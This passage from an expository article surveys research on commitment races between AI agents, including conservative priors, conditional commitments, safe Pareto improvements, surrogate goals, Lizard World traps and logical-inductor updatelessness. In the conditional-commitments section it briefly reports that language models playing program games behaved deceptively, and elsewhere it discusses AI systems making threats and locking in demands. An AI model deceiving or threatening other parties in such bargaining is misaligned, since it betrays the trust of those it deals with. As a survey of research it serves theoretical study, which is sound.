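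On 13 April, a day after posting the main argument, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The doubt was that agents might imagine each other accurately by accident. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, so that it yields to any agent that bound itself irrevocably without knowing about the exception. Adding the exception seems harmless, since it can't encourage agents that don't know about it. But if many agents add it, binding oneself without further thought becomes a winning strategy again.

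Kokotajlo suggests something similar for an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. The agent could make one cautious commitment early, which is to let the inductor keep running but avoid thinking about what hostile agents might do until it finds a good bargaining strategy. A conservative prior could include this rule. The agent would delay nearly all its decisions and learn freely about the rest of the world, but wouldn't let early guesses about its rivals affect what it does.

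It may be hard to keep the two kinds of learning apart. Soto points out that thinking about the incentives in a game reveals something about how other players will act. The first bargainer needed to learn that the Nash solution exists, which is a fact about bargaining theory but also a strong hint about what someone else might demand. Not looking also has a drawback. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out their steering wheel. The blindfold makes the gesture useless, but the driver must then choose using only its prior, as an early committer does.

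### Conditional commitments

Other proposals change the situation the agents face, so that an agent loses less by waiting or by clashing with another. One lets agents make commitments that depend on each other's. Two programs that can read each other's code before a game can each promise to cooperate if the other has made the same promise. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early versions as brittle, because they worked only if the two programs matched exactly. Later work has made them more flexible. The survey also reports that language models playing such games have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

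Conditional commitments don't prevent clashes when each side expects the other to give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. Each assistant thinks the other is likely to insist on its favorite time unless it meets a program that never gives way. Each therefore submits such a program as its best reply, and they fail to agree on a time.

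The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, describes a similar problem in its April 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems. Two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60 per cent unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an agent known to back down in that case encourages others to make high demands, just as the driver who waits encourages others to bluff, so each system may prefer to commit without this exception.

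The order of commitments can also matter. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies games in which one player has information, the other acts on it, and they can promise payments in advance. If both commit at once, they can end up in an equilibrium worse than any in the original game. If the player who acts on the information commits first, an efficient outcome is always possible.

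Smaller commitments may be safer. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proves that players who take turns making small commitments before a game can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and improves on a given starting equilibrium for everyone. A cautious agent could follow such a procedure and keep most of its options open at each step. But the improvement is measured from the starting equilibrium, and in a commitment race each side may expect the equilibrium it prefers.

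### A delay before commitments bind

Under a protocol called Boomerang, agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time of each, such as the Ethereum network or one run by an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it until then. The maker submits its final decision in coded form and reveals it only after the delay. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the maker can't use it to pressure others in the meantime. When two commitments clash, only the agent that published later may make its decision depend on the other's.

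For example, Alice commits to daring one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Without the protocol, they crash. The protocol lets Bob decide to withdraw if Alice doesn't, but she can't make her decision depend on his. Bob could still refuse to withdraw, but both know who was first and that he has a safe way out, so he will probably swerve. A further rule lets them replace a hasty result with one that is better for both. If Bob would lose 20 by swerving, he could offer to call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop.

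Under this protocol, an agent can stake a claim and keep thinking, which suits a cautious agent better than choosing between committing and waiting. But it can think only until the delay ends, and agents still race to publish first. Agents could also bind themselves outside the system, for instance by changing their own code, and the protocol's author considers preventing this the hardest part of the proposal. The system also cannot record when agents reason about each other, and that timing determines who is first in Kokotajlo's sense.

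### Making clashes less costly

Bargaining solutions and fairness rules require the parties to agree about what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids that requirement. It changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries could agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Neither has to lower its demands, and they avoid a real war.

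In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct such changes for Chicken. The players commit to act on the result of a symbolic "token" version of the game, then play it. In one example, both lose 9 if they both dare, a player who dares alone gets 5 while the other gets 1, and both get 3 if they both swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this in an ordinary game, but combined with payments between the players, it raises their total payoff enough to improve the results.

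| Result | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change which strategy has the higher expected utility, so the players should play the token game just as they would have played the original. The token game therefore doesn't make anyone more willing to wait instead of committing to dare, but if both players dare, they lose 2 each instead of 9.

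Payments can't improve every game in this way. In the version of Chicken where each driver loses 10 in a crash, the payoffs of every other result add up to zero, so no payment could improve any of those results for one driver without making the other worse off. Improving only the crash would change the drivers' incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a promise to an outsider in advance. The drivers promise that if they both dare in the token game, they will avoid the real crash and pay the outsider 10 each. If one meeting in a hundred would end in a crash, the promise is worth 0.2, or 0.1 to each driver, which equals the average loss when a tenth of drivers commit early. But a driver who has committed rashly still loses 10 when it meets another, so the scheme compensates drivers on average without protecting any of them from a bad commitment.

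Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements to token games much more common and larger, but also tended to make it harder for the players to choose between improvements.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their scheme, each program keeps its original demand but also lists outcomes it would accept if the demands clash. If the two lists overlap, the programs take one of the shared outcomes. Under certain assumptions, each player will prefer a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 instead of 0 in the meeting example. In Chicken, it would be −1 instead of −10, so a driver would lose no more by clashing than by yielding.

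This protection could encourage agents to demand more. If two committed drivers lose only 1 each when they meet, more drivers will want to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that agents choose their programs independently, can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The first assumption is doubtful in a commitment race, where agents try to influence each other by committing first. However, the Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need this assumption. The Center also says the published scheme offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder, but it expects this can be fixed.

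An agent that makes a crude commitment early may later be unable to join a safe Pareto improvement, but an agent can also act too late. In one kind of improvement, the agent gives its successor a *surrogate goal*, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal, so that anyone who threatens the successor will threaten the surrogate goal instead. If the threat is carried out, the agent's original goal is unharmed. The Center says this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting threats to target the surrogate goal, may demand more because it has less to lose from them, which gives others less reason to accept the arrangement.

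Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center gives the example of an AI system that is not allowed to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by adding a narrow exception in advance.

A conservative prior would therefore have to allow some commitments of this kind early on. But it allows exceptions only for well-understood cases, and it is still largely an open question when agents would agree to safe Pareto improvements. The Center sees a similar danger that efforts to stop AI systems from ruling out these improvements might also delay commitments that would support them.

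## Whether a broad prior can be kept from dictating strange policies

The priors in the examples so far cover only a few possibilities, such as two types of driver or a handful of standards of fairness. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a much broader prior, because evidence can't raise the probability of anything that started at zero. But a broad prior also includes strange worlds, some of which reward an agent for following a particular policy everywhere. An updateless agent keeps giving these worlds their original weight even after it learns that it lives in none of them, so they can override a preference for waiting that the rest of the prior supports.

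### Lizard World

Demski's example, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, is Lizard World. An agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth and to living among lizards who value updating for its own sake. The lizards will richly reward an agent whose policy, on Earth as well as at home, is the one an agent that updates would follow. Since an agent that updates refuses to pay Omega after losing the toss, an updateless agent with this prior may refuse too, although it lives on Earth and will never meet a lizard. (The lizards have to overlook its motive, because an agent that updates would never give something up on Earth for a reward in another branch.)

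Even very improbable lizards can change the agent's policy if their reward is large enough. Suppose the prior gives them a probability of 0.001. A policy of paying Omega then has an expected gain of 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945, and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of 0.001 times the lizards' reward. The agent refuses if the reward is above about $4.95 million.

| Prior probability of the lizards | Reward above which the agent refuses Omega |
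|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.001 | $4.95 million |
| 0.000001 | $4.95 billion |

These figures assume that the prior made Omega's visit to Earth certain. If the prior gave the visit a one-in-a-million chance, and the agent expected no other bargains of this kind, a policy of paying would be worth about half a cent. A $5 reward from lizards with a probability of 0.001 could then outweigh it. Theorists who say that UDT pays Omega are assuming that nothing else in the prior affects the decision, which Demski considers a large assumption.

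### Worlds that reward haste

Lizards with different tastes could defeat a cautious prior directly, by rewarding any agent that fixes its actions before it has thought. In the earlier example with two actions and two states, committing at once was worth 5 and thinking first was worth 9. If the prior gives these lizards a probability of 0.001, the agent commits when their reward is above 3,996. In Chicken, when 1 per cent of opponents were stubborn, learning first was worth only 0.09 more than committing to dare, so at the same probability a reward of 90 is enough to make the driver commit.

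An agent that updates would also be tempted, since neither agent has yet seen anything that rules out the lizards. But the updating agent could drop the plan once it saw that it was on Earth, unless it had physically bound itself, while the updateless agent would keep to the plan.

An opponent who yields only to visible commitments also rewards committing early. The expected gain from committing early is an average over every such opponent in the prior, including very unlikely ones who offer a great deal. The cautious prior has one advantage, which is that the agent is certain to face the choice of whether to wait. The gain from waiting therefore counts in full, while the gain from an unlikely offer is discounted by its probability. Later choices are less protected. If the agent discovers something its prior considered very unlikely, such as an obscure standard of fairness, responding well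 to it adds little to expected value under the prior, and a small reward in some other world can outweigh it.

### Whether strange worlds cancel out

A commenter under Demski's post objected that a broad prior also contains anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward. Lizards can affect the agent's policy only if the prior gives more weight to one side than to the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He expected that an agent with a broad prior not designed to avoid this problem would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

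Partial cancellation doesn't help much. Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.001 to the lizards and 0.0009 to anti-lizards, who offer the same reward for paying Omega. This cancels nine tenths of the lizards' influence, but the agent still refuses to pay if the reward is above about $49 million. For the agent to pay when the reward is $1 billion, the two probabilities would have to differ by less than about 0.000005. The usual ways of constructing priors don't ensure such close agreement.

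There is also a reason to expect an imbalance with early commitments. Bargainers are familiar both with opponents who give way to visible commitments and with people who punish anyone who tries to pressure them. Which group has more weight in the prior depends on beliefs about how other agents behave, so an agent can't settle the question by pointing out that every imaginable reward has an opposite.

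### How far bounded utility helps

If utility has no upper limit, improbable worlds are a problem for expected utility itself. A common way to build a broad prior gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, halving that probability for each extra bit in the program. But a program needs few extra bits to describe a far larger reward. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, but may be enough to raise the lizards' reward from a million dollars to 10¹⁰⁰ dollars.

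*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under priors of roughly this kind, a computable utility function has a well-defined expected value only if it is bounded. The proof constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) concludes that an agent cannot choose between policies by expected utility if its utility function is unbounded, computable and dependent only on what it perceives. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest remedy. Another is to leave some computable worlds out of the prior, but that gives up some of the breadth the agent wanted for learning.

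A bound makes the sum well defined, but it limits the lizards' influence only if it is fairly low. Suppose the agent values each dollar equally up to a maximum and gives no value to dollars beyond it. With a maximum of $1 million, lizards with a probability of 0.001 can add at most $1,000 to the value of refusing, so the agent pays Omega. With a maximum of $1 billion, they can outweigh Omega's offer even if their probability is five in a million. An agent that cares about the fate of whole civilisations needs a bound high enough to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones at that scale, and strange worlds can then outweigh the much smaller stakes of its everyday decisions.

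Demski considers another way a bound might help. The lizards may reward behavior in many worlds, which is a simpler hypothesis than one that singles out Earth. If a limited reward is spread over a million worlds, only a millionth of it depends on what the agent does on Earth. But if the lizards reward only agents that refuse such offers in every world, an agent that pays even once on Earth forfeits the whole reward.

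### Traps that look like the ordinary world

A bad prior can also trap agents that update. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised agent that updates a prior covering every computable environment. They prove that for any computable policy, some such prior makes AIXI stick to it unless the policy's expected future reward becomes very low. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the trap doesn't depend on enormous payoffs.

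They build the prior by mixing a standard one with a trap. The trap produces the same observations and rewards as the standard prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the trap gives it a reward of zero for ever. For some small number ε, the relative weights are

1/(1 + ε) for the trap and ε/(1 + ε) for the standard prior.

With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that the trap is real. Departing from the policy earns nothing if it is, so the expected value of departing is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects obeying to be worth more than 0.01. Nothing it observes changes its estimate of the trap, because the trap and the standard prior make identical predictions while it obeys.

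This qualifies Demski's earlier reply that an updateless agent suffers more from a bad prior. An agent that updates can rule out Lizard World by seeing that it isn't among lizards, but it can't rule out a trap that looks like the ordinary world as long as the agent obeys. An updateless agent is vulnerable to both. Demski adds that designers can correct the value estimates of an agent that updates by giving it feedback, but feedback doesn't change how much weight an updateless agent's prior gives a strange world.

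Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem for AIXI. If the agent departs from the policy once and nothing terrible happens, it knows the trap isn't real. Exploration doesn't help against the lizards, because their reward depends on how the agent behaves on Earth but arrives somewhere else.

The theorem can also favor caution, because the chosen policy could be to wait. Suppose the trap punishes only commitments made in the first thousand steps and behaves normally afterwards. The same proof shows that the agent will wait for a thousand steps, provided it expects more than ε from waiting. Since environments in this setting respond only to what the agent actually does, an updateless agent would wait too. So in theory, a broad prior can force an agent to wait. But it does this by making the agent almost certain of an imaginary punishment, and the same construction could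 force the agent into a rash commitment.

### Hypotheses that value other worlds

In Lizard World, rewards in one world depend on behavior in another. An agent's values can create the same dependence without lizards or predictors. In the puppies and rainbows example from *Geometric UDT*, where rainbows are worth 100 and puppies 90, this happens when the hypotheses are nosy neighbors, meaning that under each hypothesis, what the system makes matters equally in both worlds. The table compares the two versions of the example and adds a fourth policy, making whatever people don't value.

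| The system's policy | Each hypothesis values its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbors, the system scores no better by making what people value than by making what they don't, so it gains nothing by learning what they value.

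A slightly nosy hypothesis can dominate the others if its goals are much easier to achieve, even if the others aren't nosy at all. Suppose that under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in the other world are worth a fraction k of what they are worth in its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50k, and making whatever people value is still worth 95, so the system stops acting on what it learns when k is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10, making whatever people value would be worth 55, and k would only have to be above 0.1.

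A hypothesis about one world can take account of another. Demski explains that a utility function scores a world by checking which statements are true in it, and some of those statements describe other worlds. If they include mathematical statements, mathematics contains an adequate description of both the puppy world and the rainbow world. A simpler example is someone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, even when nobody is running it. If a puppy hypothesis counts puppy-like patterns there, it is already a nosy neighbor.

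One response is to give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. People who oppose torture, for instance, generally oppose it even in societies that approve of it. A prior that excluded all such hypotheses could exclude the correct one.

Nosy hypotheses could also cause problems for an agent that is learning which prior is correct. One of two candidate priors might favor early vows and also assign value to vows the agent makes in worlds where that prior is wrong. If that value is high enough, the agent will make vows everywhere, even after learning that the other prior is correct.

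### Two definitions of learning

Demski gives two definitions of learning for an agent like this. Let P₀ be its prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated on everything it observed up to time n.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must therefore eventually act as plain UDT would with its original prior (n = 0) and with each updated prior. This is possible only if the same decisions eventually become optimal under all these priors.

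An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if at each time t it follows UDT with the prior

P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

This agent uses beliefs that may be well out of date, but it eventually takes every observation into account, so it doesn't have to keep agreeing with its original prior.

Suppose that Omega visits every week and that f(t) is one tenth of the number of weeks so far, rounded down. If Omega always uses the same coin, the agent learns the result in the first week but keeps acting on its original even odds for nine weeks. In the tenth week it takes the first week's observation into account and stops paying, having lost $900. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never takes the latest toss into account in time to refuse, so it keeps paying, which is what Demski wants. If f grew faster, with f(t) = t, the agent would update on everything,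 and Demski notes that this would still count as Learning-UDT if all the priors ended up agreeing.

Learning-UDT is impossible in the case with a single coin, because the agent would pay every week forever under its original prior but would never pay under that prior updated on the first toss. The same happens with lizards who judge every decision the agent will ever make. But if the lizards judge only the agent's first hundred replies to Omega, they don't affect its choices after that. From then on, the agent would pay on Earth under either its original prior or one updated on being there. Learning-UDT therefore restricts which priors an agent can have, whereas Eventual Learning changes the rule for using them.

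Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and offers it mainly to show how badly UDT can fail to learn. Neither definition is strong enough to keep an agent from committing too early. Learning-UDT doesn't constrain what the agent does at first. Eventual Learning does, but early on it has the agent follow UDT with a prior updated on few or no observations, and that prior may favor a rash commitment. An agent with such a prior could swear the first bargainer's oath on its first day and still satisfy either definition by learning well afterward.

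### Limiting dependence between branches

Under plain UDT, the prior has to limit cross-branch dependence for learning to be possible, but it can't rule it out entirely. The responsive driver in Chicken reacts to what the agent would do if it saw the driver dare, and Omega reacts to what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way. An agent whose prior excluded all such dependence would do badly against both.

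Diffractor's work on UDT1.01 includes a way to measure the dependence. Let μ(h) be the prior probability that the agent reaches a situation h, and let m(h) be the influence of its action there on some event elsewhere, such as whether the lizards pay. An influence of 0.03 means that changing the action changes the event's probability by 3 percentage points. Roughly, the agent acts for the sake of its present situation when μ(h) is larger than m(h), and for the sake of the other event when m(h) is larger.

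The proposed limit is that the influences on any one event must add up to no more than 1. Then

Σ μ(h) over situations where m(h) > μ(h) ≤ Σ m(h) ≤ 1.

The left side is the number of times the agent expects to act for the sake of the other event, so on average this happens at most once in its life. The limit doesn't hold for the lizards, because every decision the agent makes affects whether they pay.

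The limit holds automatically in worlds where each action contributes separately to an event's probability, because the contributions can't add up to more than 1. If actions in 200 situations could each add 0.01, some policy could raise the probability by 2, which is impossible. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that rewards only a perfect record, because a single lapse loses the whole reward, so the contributions aren't separate.

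This is one of the few precise statements of what a prior would need to stop an agent's ignorant early self from controlling it forever, but it has two weaknesses as a protection against early commitments. First, the average is weighted by the prior's own probabilities, so the agent may defer to old plans indefinitely if events unfold in a way that was very improbable under the prior, which is likely if the prior is bad. Second, the agent may use up its single expected exception on its first decision, which might be an irrevocable commitment.

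Demski suggests that limited computing power may itself put some limit on how much a broad prior can distort an agent's policy. Dependence between branches exists only in the agent's beliefs, as when it believes that Omega's simulation of it is accurate, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. But a single belief can cover any number of situations. For example, "Lizards reward every refusal" applies to every offer the agent will ever receive. The suggestion therefore works only if the agent has to represent each dependence separately.

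A commenter proposed a different way to rely on limited computing power. An agent gains more from thinking about probable worlds that take little computation to analyse than from thinking about Lizard World, and lizards with similar limits would have little reason to think about Earth. This is plausible for an agent that decides what to think about before it chooses a policy. But the agent would be leaving some worlds out of its calculation, and early in its thinking it might leave out the unfamiliar bargainer too.

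Such a limit may not hold in the real world, and Demski's Interlocutor suspects that a prior which assumes it does is deluded. Demski compares the limit to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this is strictly true, but an agent that took every possible trap seriously would never explore.

### The state of the open problem

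In 2024 Demski listed as an open problem whether anyone can specify a rich prior that systematically avoids these traps, so that an agent following plain UDT satisfies Learning-UDT. He also asked whether such an agent could learn to behave optimally in a broad class of situations that includes counterfactual mugging. A solution would have to let the agent learn to pay Omega when each toss is new, while preventing imaginary worlds from controlling its policy forever.

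Nobody has published such a prior. LessWrong's list of posts on the approach of Macé and colleagues was last edited in May 2026, and its latest post is *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT has no reason to modify itself, but their proofs don't solve the problem. The proofs assume that only outward behavior affects utility. The lizards reward outward behavior, so an agent can satisfy that assumption and still obey them.

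*Geometric UDT* does better against some strange worlds than others. Its bargain rules out any policy that leaves a hypothesis worse off than it would be if the agent updated. If an updating agent would wait, lizards who reward haste can't make the agent commit, because committing would leave more ordinary hypotheses worse off. But the lizards in Demski's original example already get what they want from an agent that updates, so if they count as a separate hypothesis, they can veto any payment to Omega, however improbable that hypothesis is.

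A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes that agents should be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. The commenter believes, but has not yet proved, that something like Eventual Learning follows from a condition in a related theory, which requires an agent's regret over missed opportunities to become negligible in the long run. Such an agent would stop paying Omega over a digit of π that it had calculated long ago. It would still be updateless about whether it lives on Earth or among lizards, so its prior would need some other protection against the lizards.

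## Whether the prior can be chosen before the thinking it protects

An updateless agent needs a prior before it can choose a policy. For a coin toss, it can assume even odds. But forming a sensible prior about what other agents' programs will do takes a lot of computation, and that computation may reveal what those agents have committed to. An updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy before learning this, but if it chooses before doing the computation, it has to rely on poor beliefs.

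Suppose an agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, which improves them in stages. The agent runs the inductor for n stages, picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities at that stage, and keeps to that policy however long it goes on thinking. Its prior is the inductor's probabilities at stage n, so choosing the prior means choosing n.

Suppose this agent plays Chicken against drivers that are also programs. At first it guesses that 1 per cent of them are stubborn and will dare whatever it does. After more stages it learns the true share, and later still it can run its opponent's program to see what the opponent will do. The table gives the agent's average payoff on two roads, assuming the responsive drivers can predict the agent.

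| When the agent fixes its policy | 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn | 50 per cent are stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| At its first guess | 0.45 | −4.5 |
| Once it knows the share | 0.45 | −1 |
| Once it has run its opponent's program | −1 | −1 |

The best time for the agent to stop thinking is neither very early nor very late. If it stops too early, it commits to daring and crashes into half the traffic on the second road. If it stops too late, it swerves for any driver it learns will dare, so the responsive drivers dare as well.

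There may be no time when the agent knows enough to choose a good prior but hasn't yet learned what its rival will do. A rival can commit itself with a very short program, such as one that always dares, and the agent may work out what that program does long before it knows anything about drivers in general. To avoid learning this, the agent would have to choose its prior after very little thinking, when a logical inductor's beliefs have no useful guarantees.

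A defender of the conservative prior can reply that the early beliefs don't have to be good. Demski wrote in 2019 that they must at least reflect how poor they are, so that the agent avoids choosing a policy quickly. But a policy of waiting must also specify what the later self may do with what it learns. If the later self may use everything, the driver ends up in the bottom row of the table. If it must ignore some things, the early self has to choose which ones using its beliefs at stage n. Ideally those beliefs would already allow for everything that later thinking might turn up, but Demski said that nobody had found a way to construct such beliefs.

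### Planned and unplanned observations

Diffractor's UDT1.01 describes the problem more exactly. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could decide beforehand how to react to it. A policy is then a lookup table with an entry for each series of plannable observations. To fill in the table, the agent has to estimate, for example, how its wartime decisions affect the chance of war. Diffractor calls these estimates *unplanned* observations. They work like observations because they change what the agent does, but the table has no entries for them.

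The driver can plan in advance how to respond to seeing the other car, and it is updateless about that. It has no plan for what it will estimate the share of stubborn drivers to be, so it simply reacts to the estimate.

The agent could add the estimate to the table, with an entry such as "if the share turns out to be above 2/11, yield". But filling in the larger table requires further estimates, such as how daring after an estimate of 1 per cent would affect its payoff in the case where the estimate is 50 per cent. The agent has no plan for those estimates either. The table also grows very fast. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 possible situations. Because an action in one can affect what happens in another, the agent needs about a million numbers to describe its environment, even under one of Diffractor's simplifying assumptions. If its thinking adds ten more yes-or-no results, it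 has about a million situations and needs about a trillion numbers.

No agent can plan for all of its own thinking. This includes a cautious agent, because its judgement that waiting is better than committing is also an unplanned observation. Diffractor concludes that agents will have to "learn how to act like we aren't learning", and aims for something weaker than full updatelessness. The goal is for an agent that uses its estimates freely never to do worse than if it had committed in advance to an action that ignores them. UDT1.01 was an attempt at this.

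### Letting the agent decide when to stop

In 2011, Wei Dai tried to make the stopping time part of the decision, an idea he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. The idea began with a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two updateless agents play it once. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more time. While deciding, B is likely to simulate A and learn A's choice. B then treats that choice as fixed and defects.

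Wei Dai thought both agents, A and B, should turn themselves into the same program, K, which simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both became K within a time limit. It would then do no harm for B to simulate A, because B would learn that A defects unless B becomes K too.

UDT2 therefore chooses both which program to become and how long to think first. The agent pauses its reasoning at intervals and compares all the programs it could become at that point. One of them continues the reasoning for another period and then repeats the comparison, so the agent can always defer the choice.

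Another of Wei Dai's examples shows why the time matters. In a version of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts that it will take only the closed box if the simulated agent chooses to within that time. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps to decide. If it uses them all, Omega will not have predicted that it takes only the closed box, whatever it finally decides.

UDT2 leaves open how the agent can tell, at each interruption, whether more thinking is worth the delay. The agent is supposed to get the answer from a "math intuition module", whose early answers may be bad. When Wei Dai reposted the idea, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists commitment races among the unsolved problems because they extend into *logical time*, the order in which agents work things out about each other.

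### A logical inductor has no prior to return to

Another approach is to let the agent think for as long as it likes and then return to its earlier beliefs. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this is hard. In his example, an agent can take 5 or 10. It knows a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

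Suppose the reward is 100. An agent that takes 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0 averages 57.5. An agent that decides after learning the bit takes the 10 either way and averages 10. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. If someone refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide, refusing reveals that they are hiding something, so it can be worth refusing at other times too, even if that has some social downside.

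With ordinary probabilities, the agent could go back to the even odds it had before learning the bit. A logical inductor doesn't produce its later beliefs by updating a fixed prior, so it has no prior to go back to. Researchers tried to get around this with universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that never see any facts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about what computations output. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski offered a substitute, but it works only if someone first solves the other obstacle in Garrabrant's title by supplying a theory of what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

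In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant treats the difficulty as one of handing over control. An agent that is uncertain only about coins can leave its later self instructions that it fully understands, but an agent that is uncertain about logic has to hand over to a program that will be more capable than it is and that it doesn't understand, and it needs that program to keep serving its purposes. An agent with a conservative prior leaves nearly everything to its later self, so it relies on this handover more than agents with other priors do.

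### Choosing a policy early and using it late

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, offers the most precise proposal. The agent uses the inductor twice. At an early stage f(n), it chooses a policy that says how to use the inductor's beliefs at the much later stage n. In symbols,

p* = argmaxₚ E_f(n)[U | policy = p], and the action is p*(Pₙ),

where E_f(n) is the expectation by the early beliefs and Pₙ stands for the later ones. The agent doesn't have to plan for every later belief separately, because p* is a program that can process whatever it receives.

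Demski suggests f(n) = log n as an example. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that will think for a million stages chooses its policy after about 20. An agent would have to think for about 10³⁰ stages in total to choose its policy after 100.

The method handles several standard problems in the long run. If Omega's offer depends on a digit of π, the agent learns to pay provided the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent could work out the prediction and then take both boxes. An agent that selects its policy early enough decides to take one box before it can work out the prediction. The predictor can follow this early calculation, so it fills the box.

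If f grows more slowly, the agent will also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but it chooses its policy with cruder beliefs. Demski says the agent has "to accept crazier possibilities" to take such offers. He calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought it sounded very close to UDT2. Demski agreed that his method probably solves nothing UDT2 wouldn't, but said that it can be defined precisely and that f sets how updateless the agent is.

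Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for offers like Omega's at the start and decide at once how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise such offers. An agent that hopes to spot a commitment race before it starts thinking has the same problem.

Demski argues that no choice of f helps in one case. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with nothing, if the agent crosses only as an experiment. If the agent had a proof that crossing is worth nothing, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would be worth nothing. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this implication can also prove that crossing is worth nothing. It then stops crossing, even if it began with the correct belief that crossing is safe. A slower f only postpones this.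 Demski had not checked the argument in detail and Christiano doubted it, but if it is right, further reasoning can lead an agent to replace a good policy with a bad one.

### Why another level of choice doesn't help

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested adding a level. The agent would run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs at f(n). It would then use the beliefs at f(n) to decide how to act on the beliefs at n. If n is a million and f is the same as before, the agent would make its first choice after about four stages.

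Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra levels protect the agent more from information it would be better off not using, but that the earliest level then makes sillier decisions. The same trade-off returns, as does the question of how fast f should grow. He sees no general way around the trade-off, because an agent that knows exactly which information to use must either have thought for a long time, and so have learned from that thinking, or have been lucky with its prior.

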